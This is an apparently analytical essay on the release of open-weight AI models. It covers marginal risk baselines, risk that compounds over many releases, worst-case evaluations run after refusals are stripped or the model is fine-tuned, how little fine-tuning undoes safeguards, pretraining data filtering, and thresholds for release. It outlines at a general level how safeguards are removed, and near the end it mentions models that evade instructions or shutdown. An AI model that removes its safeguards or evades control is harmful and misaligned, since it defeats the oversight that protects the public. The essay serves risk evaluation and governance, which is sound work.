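Even with good evidence, the answer depends on the baseline the release is compared with. For example, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack that AISI and CAISI simulated.

| Baseline | Evidence | Does Kimi K3 add risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | A search engine doesn't carry out any of the attack by itself | Yes, a lot |
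| Closed models, ignoring their safeguards | The best American models reached step 28.5 | No |
| Closed models, with their safeguards | Depends on how much help attackers can get past the safeguards | Unclear |
| Open models already published | GLM-5.2 reached step 11 | Yes |

The number of steps measures capability, not harm, so this is only part of a marginal risk analysis, but it shows that two reviewers could accept the same test results and still disagree about Kimi K3. The last row is also out of date. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, a comparison with published open models would now show that Kimi K3 adds little, even though Kimi K3 hasn't changed.

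Companies also argue over whether the comparison should count a closed model's safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic called Z.AI's GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. More capable closed models were available at the time, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic's comparison counts the filters and account bans that protect its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, as Z.AI would have in one that left safeguards out. Still, leaving them out is harder to defend, because an attacker can't use abilities that a closed model's safeguards block. Kapoor and colleagues, however, warn against assuming that closed models are safer.

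The other baselines suit different questions. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should compare publishing them with hosting the same model. A government that wants to know whether blocking one release would prevent harm should compare that release with the open models people already have. To learn how much AI has changed the overall danger, it should compare the present with a world without AI.

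Tse and colleagues base the amount of scrutiny on how a release compares with the leading closed models, and reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for releases that exceed them. This saves effort, but no open release would receive the top level of scrutiny while open models trail closed ones. They also say that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. They suggest setting conditions in advance that trigger a new evaluation of what has changed.

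### Ten small increases

A baseline that moves with every release also allows risk to accumulate. If a rule allows any release that raises overall risk by no more than 5%, and each developer compares its model with the world as the previous release left it, a series of releases can each comply while together raising risk by more than 5%.

| Releases so far | Overall risk (100 at the start) | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
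|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

All the releases pass, and no developer has broken the rule or made a mistake in its analysis. But each release multiplies the risk by 1.05, so after ten releases the risk is about 1.63 times what it was, and after fifteen it has more than doubled.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, likewise says that increases in risk from successive releases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", even if each one looks acceptable. It calls the underlying estimate complex and dependent on context, and gives no figure for how much these increases have already compounded.

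The real increase could well be smaller than in the table. Two similar models published in the same week don't each add 5%, and defenders patch software and improve their filters between releases. Many of the 37 families in Paskov and colleagues' review probably added nothing to the worst risks.

But evaluators could easily miss increases of this size. If one model succeeds in 30% of attacks and its successor in 31.5%, a tester would need roughly 15,000 attempts with each to detect the difference reliably. AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks. Developers could therefore truthfully report "no significant increase" ten times in a row while the increases added up.

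### Clauses about rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks include a baseline that can shift with what other developers release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

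Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but its logic is easy to follow. If criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, strict limits on OpenAI's version will inconvenience customers and stop few attacks. The public announcement is also a check, because outsiders can dispute it. Two companies bound by the same clause could not take turns weakening their safeguards, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's.

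It works much less well when the rival's model is open-weight, because almost any filter on a hosted model is more protective than safeguards that users can remove. The condition about overall risk is then almost the only effective limit, and OpenAI would be assessing that risk after the rival had already increased it. This works like the 5% rule, with OpenAI's own judgement replacing the 5% figure. Even without invoking the clause, the company considers the baseline risk from other developers' models whenever it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

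Anthropic started from a stricter position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", a test that doesn't mention other developers' models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Version 3.0 of the policy moved away from hard commitments in February 2026, and version 3.4 (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

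In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy's regular risk reports do help with the baseline problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is supposed to be candid in them about a model's absolute risk even where its marginal risk is small. Readers can then see the total risk rising, whether or not the company thinks it could have prevented the rise alone.

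### Why compare at all, and with what

Defenders of open release argue that refusing any model whose absolute risk is too high, without any comparison, could rule out any useful technology. Criminals use search engines, encryption and chemistry textbooks, and the free security tools in Kapoor and colleagues' example help attackers as well as defenders. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, with restrictions only where they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. It argues that we don't restrict groceries or electricity without compelling evidence of harm.

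The essay is right about the need for a comparison. Its demand for confident evidence before any restriction is less convincing, because NTIA had already explained why such evidence may come too late. Its claim that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages" was debatable in August 2025 and is no longer plausible for cyberattacks.

So the comparison should stay, but its baseline can be fixed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI cleared its gpt-oss models partly by comparing them with other available models, which they call "a moving target". A fixed baseline would give every release the same starting point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to build one. It first estimates the risk from attackers who don't use language models, drawing on historical rates, incident reports and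 expert review, and then estimates the risk the models add.

A fixed baseline would solve the cumulative problem. If the rule allowed a total rise of 25% from the baseline, the first four releases in the table would pass and the fifth would fail. A rival's reckless release would use up some of the allowance instead of making room for more. Results would also be easier to compare if developers agreed on the baseline. They are unlikely to agree soon, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

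It would not show how large the allowance should be, or whether a model's benefits justify using some of it. It would also become outdated as software, defences and criminals change, and by 2030 an estimate of what attackers could do without AI will be largely guesswork.

The most awkward case arises when earlier releases have already used up the allowed increase in risk. Suppose ten releases have raised the risk by 63%, and Larch is no more dangerous than the tenth. Larch fails against the fixed baseline, but withholding it would prevent almost no harm because the other ten models are still available. Publishing both figures would at least make clear that the risk is too high and that withholding Larch won't reduce it. The remaining options are mostly outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software or, for biological risks, controlling physical materials. Thinking Machines Lab's *A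 Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) includes a similar consideration in a developer's release decision, which covers whether the world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe.

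## Assessing what others can make from the weights

Every comparison in the last section needs a figure for how dangerous a model is, and that figure depends on which version of the model people test. Larch broke into a simulated office network in three of ten attempts. Suppose it refused to continue in some of the other seven, and would otherwise have succeeded in two of those. Anyone who removes the refusals would then have a model that succeeds in five of ten attempts, exactly the company's limit for release. A little extra training on hacking could raise that to six.

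A worst-case evaluation tests what a capable adversary could get from a model after modifying it. Safeguard durability is how well a safeguard built into the weights survives later modification. Researchers usually measure it by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the safeguard. A company that only sells a model's answers needs these assessments much less, because its customers can't change the weights.

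### What ordinary tests miss

Developers have often estimated the harm from an open release by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), points out that these refusal rates describe the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

One test asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI modified the model, it scored higher than the experts. A tester who relied on the first score would have concluded that the model couldn't help an attacker.

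Refusals also make models harder to compare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or on biology with possible weapons uses. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Claude's refusals are part of the protection a criminal would face, but if GLM-5.2 had refused as often, SaferAI would have learned very little about what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

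The "worst case" is less unusual than its name suggests. People already share large numbers of models with their safeguards removed, so many people will have a model like the one tested without refusals.

### The safety gap grows with the model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. It covers the biochemical and cyber abilities of open-weight Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger.

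The way they calculate the gap helps explain why. For biology, they multiply the share of test questions a model answers correctly by the share of harmful requests it complies with. For example, two hypothetical models might both comply with 10% of harmful requests as released and 90% once somebody has removed the safeguards. If the smaller model answers 35% of the questions correctly, its score rises from 3.5 to 31.5, a gap of 28 points. If the larger one answers 75% correctly, its score rises from 7.5 to 67.5, a gap of 60. The larger model's gap is wider because removing its safeguards exposes more knowledge, even though those safeguards are no weaker than the smaller model's.

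The finding means that a test of the released version understates the risk most for the largest models, where an error matters most. It doesn't show that safeguards get easier to remove as models grow. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a web page about the same software, says more cautiously that the gap "often widens" with scale. The formula also gives some credit for guessing. The biology questions have four options, so a model that picked answers at random would still show a gap of 20 points under the same assumptions.

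### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

An adversary can remove a model's refusals, and one with enough money and skill can also train the model to be better at a dangerous task. OpenAI tested for both before it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed it couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because an adversary who could wouldn't need gpt-oss. The researchers then acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers'. They produced one version of the model that almost never refused and others specialised in biology or hacking, and released none of them. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought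 the model was nowhere near dangerous in that respect.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The open-weight models represented what people could already download.

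| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better than all of them |
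| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | Three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The modified model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

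The hacking results were less dramatic. Extra training raised the model's score on professional-level security puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. On simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

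Repeated attempts could have made up for some of this. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence in 2025, but it is little guide to what later models can do. Every model in the study scored zero on simulated networks. Less than a year later, an unmodified Kimi K3 was getting about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

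### How far to trust the result

Some of the study's flaws make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training that it did not give the rival open-weight models, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary case for the others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals, and therefore the danger that already existed.

Other flaws in the study work in the opposite direction, toward underestimating what an adversary could do. The researchers had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They used simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient adversary might improve on all three.

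The comparison with other models may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the best of those models score close to human experts on the test of practical biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for experts.

In tests of this kind, a low score helps a company release its model, and the easiest way to get one is not to try very hard. This differs from most benchmarks, where a company wants a high score and so works hard to get the best out of its model. Outsiders therefore need to check how hard the company tried as well as the result.

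OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review a draft of the methods and early results from a different model, o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider only suggestions that dealt with catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, including, by METR's count, five of the urgent ones. For example, OpenAI corrected a test that had been overestimating performance, and added training data closer to the skill that the test measured.

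The sixth urgent recommendation was to set out clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so readers who see gpt-oss's scores still can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. In the passage about those same criteria, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to how an early draft of the study differed from the published version. METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider adversaries with more resources than the study assumed, or the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and then publish the result. A more dangerous derivative seems quite likely to appear in this second way.

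### Safeguards added after training

A worst-case score would matter less if modifying a model were slow and expensive. For several years, researchers have been trying to make it so, mostly without success.

Users can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters may therefore end up with a model that refuses less than the original. The hospital should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer's results apply to the original model.

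*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method intended to make refusals and restrictions on weapons knowledge withstand deliberate attacks. It described the method as the first to be robust under the rigorous attacks it considered.

Tests by other researchers contradicted this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises two re-evaluations, by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025). Both found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning. It also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Other methods have done no better. According to *Deep Ignorance*, people can consistently undo existing techniques of this sort within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*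 puts the requirement at dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes.

The original claim's error is hard to avoid because the people who build a safeguard usually choose the attacks they test it against, and a safeguard that stops all of those may still fail against another. A shared set of attacks would help, and *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides one for stress-testing safeguards against fine-tuning and other tampering. But a benchmark contains only attacks people have already thought of, so passing it is weaker evidence that a safeguard works than failing it is that the safeguard doesn't.

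Companies have mostly not adopted these methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open releases of Meta, xAI, Z.AI or Alibaba. This is a less serious failing than it sounds, given how poorly the methods have performed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge leaves that knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried removing the dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it.

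The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A filter searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

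The researchers measured success with biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. They discarded many of the questions in the standard test because a model could get 46% of them right just by choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, so fine-tuning on the hospital's discharge letters would be less likely to weaken this kind of safeguard.

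Tse and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, but a user can still teach the model that capability. O'Brien and colleagues' entire attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a keen amateur could easily manage. They admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands more.

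They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. The harmless stand-in they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble. Nobody has worked out how much harder, or how good the collection would have to be. This difficulty would probably stop a lone novice for some time, but it would not stop a government, and one group that did the work could share the result with everybody else.

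A more basic weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models the passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the passages even though they lacked the facts themselves. One of the safeguards added after training blocked this, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

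O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such passages could read them without the model. This is a fair point about facts, but it is less convincing about help in understanding them, because a novice with a stack of virology papers may well need them explained.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Removing toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist becoming toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking ability may also be hard to filter out, since much of it is ordinary programming skill. That would fit Moonshot's finding that removing material on cyberattacks had only a modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

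### Does filtering work on larger models?

All of this would be more useful if it held for the models people worry about, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that size may help, although both used even smaller models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out various sets of viral proteins. From 35 million parameters upwards, filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but not at other proteins, and it tended to affect larger models more.

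In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, but also used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To measure durability, they counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained without any filter.

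| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, but the researchers used a gentler form of suppression on the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. General abilities declined little, though biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined somewhat more. At every model size, a safeguard added after training to a filtered model took only about one and a half times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone.

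Even so, undoing the suppression took only two million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion the largest model had trained on. The figures for filtering alone are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the results aren't directly comparable. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats, while the other study measured when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

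There is little public evidence from models at commercial scale, and it is rather discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology sources by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half of a very large amount of biology data. But before a developer can claim data removal as a safeguard, it has to test whether the model lacks the ability, and then how long it takes to restore it.

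### Evaluation in proportion to the release

The UK AI Security Institute says that two of the most important techniques for open-weight models are careful selection of training data, to reduce the risk, and audits with full access to the model, to measure it. It calls worst-case evaluation "a crucial step for open-weight releases". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

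Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, which developers designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the additional ways an open-weight model can become dangerous. They propose that developers adopt what they call proportional evaluation, in which testing must match the risks of publishing the weights. Almost none of the model families they reviewed met all four of their practices, so most developers would have to make large changes to how they work.

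Proportionality can also be an argument for doing less. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which covers evaluations that regulators require, treats proportionality as a balance between what an evaluation reveals and the burden it puts on the developer. If two tests are equally informative, the developer should be able to use the less burdensome one. Nobody can yet say reliably which tests are equally informative, so the paper recommends that researchers document both the effectiveness and the burden of the tests they design.

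The two meanings are compatible. An open release needs some tests that a hosted model doesn't, and a developer shouldn't have to run the most expensive of these tests on an obviously harmless model.

### Are worst-case tests too expensive and too pessimistic?

The objection about cost is partly valid. OpenAI had its own training software, specialist data and staff who knew how to use them. A university group publishing a small model has none of these. Requiring every developer to do a study like OpenAI's would mainly stop small developers from publishing, and their models are the least likely to be dangerous.

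The cost of a test depends heavily on the model. Fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters took O'Brien and colleagues less than a day on two processors, and Dombrowski and colleagues give their software away. A company with the money to train a model with trillions of parameters can afford to spend a small fraction of that amount on testing what others could turn it into.

Developers could also start cheaply by removing the model's refusals and measuring again, and pay for specialised training only if the result comes near their limit. This would have revealed a good deal about gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing, and the specialised training in hacking produced almost no improvement. However, gpt-oss is only one model, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively before the study. A model with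 less training might have more room to improve.

The second part of the objection is that real adversaries are less capable than the imagined one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but still identifies highly motivated users as a concern. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Few criminals have a million dollars to spend on computing, and those who do may prefer simpler methods.

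This argument is much more convincing for specialised training than for refusals. Ordinary criminals can download a version that somebody else has modified not to refuse, so the score without refusals is a fair estimate of the capability they will get. The score after expensive specialised training applies only to a few well-funded groups, at least until one of them publishes its version.

Worst-case tests can also understate the danger. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, because a better attack might have worked. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, attackers will have no deadline, and they will have tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

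An exaggerated result does no harm if the model still stays well below the limit after a well-funded attempt to make it dangerous, as OpenAI judged gpt-oss to have done. The pessimism then makes the result more persuasive. If the model crosses the limit only after a million dollars' worth of training, the developer has to decide whether anyone likely to spend that much would want to, and whether they could get the same ability elsewhere. A single score isn't enough to decide this, so the developer needs to report what the model can do as released, with refusals removed, and after further training, along with the money, skill and data that each version required.

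## Risk thresholds and release decisions for open weights

After assessing what others could make from its weights, a developer has to decide how much risk to accept. Most safety frameworks set a threshold for this, and Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The case for a lower threshold depends largely on how much protection the hosted model's access controls provide.

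### The case for a lower limit

Suppose 100 criminal groups each use a model to try to break into a company network, and half of the attempts succeed if the model cooperates. If the developer hosts the model and its controls stop 80 of the groups, the other 20 break into ten networks. If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 groups have a cooperative model and break into 50 networks. To keep the number of break-ins at ten, the developer could publish only a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten.

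Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it, so the limit also depends on hardware. If harm rises in proportion to the model's success rate, the limits that allow equal harm are:

*open limit = hosted limit × share of attackers who get past the hosted controls ÷ share who can run the published weights*

With a hosted limit of five in ten, this gives:

| Attackers stopped by the hosted controls | Attackers able to run the published weights | Equivalent open limit |
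|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 1 in 10 |
| 80% | 50% | 2 in 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 in 10 |
| 10% | 100% | 4.5 in 10 |

An open-weight model doesn't always need a lower risk threshold than a closed one. If a closed model's controls would stop half of attackers, and the cost of hardware to run the open model would also stop half, the two thresholds are the same. In practice, hardware cost is probably the weaker barrier, because attackers can rent hardware or use a copy of the model that someone else runs.

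The formula leaves out time, which strengthens the case for a lower limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models behind an API. It argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. With published weights, people may get the same warning, but the developer can't withdraw the model.

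Tse and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that hosted models can have higher capability thresholds because gatekeeping reduces the risk. But they also say that outside researchers may find an open model's dangers sooner, so its threshold could rise over time as people learn to deal with them.

A developer must avoid counting the same risk twice. If it has tested its model with the refusals removed, it has already accounted for tampering. It should then lower the risk threshold only for what the test doesn't cover, mainly that it can't monitor or recall the model after release.

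Some of the disagreement about thresholds arises because the word can mean either the amount of harm a developer will accept or the level of model ability that would produce that much harm. The acceptable amount of harm should be the same however the developer releases a model, since a victim is no better off if the attacker used an API. But an open model usually reaches that limit at a lower level of ability. A company can therefore apply the same limit on harm to every release and still refuse to release the weights of a model that it is willing to host.

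### Which measures depend on the developer

Tse and colleagues' framework is a companion to the more general Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and published in July 2026. Concordia AI also ran the biological and chemical tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied the first version. So when Tse and colleagues say that many of the general framework's protocols assume developers keep control, Concordia AI is partly criticising its own work.

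The problem is worst in the yellow zone, both frameworks' term for models too risky to release without extra protection. The general framework's protections for this zone are identity checks on users, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require the developer to control users' access to the model.

| What the general framework relies on | What Tse and colleagues propose for open weights |
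|---|---|
| Checks on users' identities | Checks by hosting platforms and deployers |
| Filters on an API | Filtering the training data, and training that makes safeguards harder to remove |
| Oversight of deployment | Indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and the derivatives that appear on public platforms |
| The developer's risk committees and review boards | The same, plus equivalent bodies at platforms, modifiers and deployers |
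| Capability triggers that assume working safeguards | More cautious triggers, and tests of modified versions |

These measures are sensible, but together they provide less protection than the safeguards they replace. A filter on an API applies to every user of that API, whereas a platform's identity check affects only people who download from that platform. Filtering the training data has the longest-lasting effect, but it works better for biology than for hacking. Tse and colleagues also recommend supplying separate models that screen prompts and answers. They accept that anyone can switch these off, and value them mostly for preventing accidents and deterring unsophisticated users.

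### Four dimensions and three zones

To set the threshold, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

- *Deployment environment* is where and how people use the model, including what rules and oversight apply there.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. For misuse, they distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a model fully, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer.
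- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do for an attacker when its safeguards are gone. For an open model this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because its firms patch software quickly or its DNA manufacturers screen orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can offset. The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the *green* zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model, and the developer can release the weights. In the *yellow* zone, the developer can offer restricted or staged access while it and the hosting platforms reduce the risk. In the *red* zone, the developer suspends the release.

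GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, shows why enabling capability has to include what further training could add. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another company with Z.AI's skill and budget could presumably have made a similar improvement. Testing GLM-5.2 only as released would therefore have missed more than half of the ExploitBench score that someone could reach by training it further.

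### Larch, hosted and open

Larch can go through the same process twice. Its yellow line is still one successful break-in out of ten, and its red line five.

| | Larch on the company's servers | Larch with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One service, with a filter, logs and an off switch | Any machine in any country, with whatever oversight its owner chooses |
| Threat source | Customers whose identities the company has checked, and people who evade the checks | All four groups at once, including professionals who can share a version without refusals |
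| Enabling capability | Three in ten, as the company runs it | Five in ten without refusals, six after further training |
| Societal resilience | Firms depend on the company to warn them or give them access | The same firms can run Larch on their own networks to look for flaws, if they have the staff and hardware |
| Zone | Yellow, so the company can offer it with its access controls | Red, so the company keeps the weights |

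The company can sell access to Larch but can't publish its weights, even though the model and the limits are the same in both columns. The decision depends on whether the developer did the extra training, because if it had measured only the version with refusals removed, the open release would have scored exactly five and stayed in the yellow zone.

The result can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the company gives Larch to the makers of common office software, who fix most of the flaws it exploits. Testers update the simulated network, and the specially trained version now succeeds in only two attempts out of ten, which moves Larch back to yellow.

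### What the framework leaves undecided

Larch's imaginary developer set the limits of one and five in ten. Tse and colleagues give no figures for how capable an open model may be, or for how much lower its threshold should be. They take their red and yellow lines from the general framework and ask for an overall judgement. Two careful developers could therefore follow every step for the same model and put it in different zones.

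Resilience is especially hard to judge for open weights. Tse and colleagues say that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but an open-weight model reaches every society on the same day. By that day, a large bank may have fixed its software while a small hospital elsewhere has not. If the threshold depends on the least prepared society, few models near the frontier would pass. If it depends on average resilience, the developer is accepting harm to people who had no say in the release.

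The framework is also unclear about whether a developer may openly release a yellow-zone model. Most of its options for these models, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting behind an API, aren't open release. It implies that a developer should publish a model only after it has become green, since a modified copy can do just as much harm at the end of a staged release as at the beginning. But it doesn't state this explicitly, and it also lists gradual release as a way to proceed with a yellow model.

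Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. But the red lines they borrow cover loss of control, so a model could cross a red line for a risk that their open-weight framework does not analyze. Their reason for leaving it out is also somewhat weak. A developer can shut down a hosted model that starts to evade instructions, but not other people's copies of an open-weight model, so one should expect a difference even before anyone has measured it.

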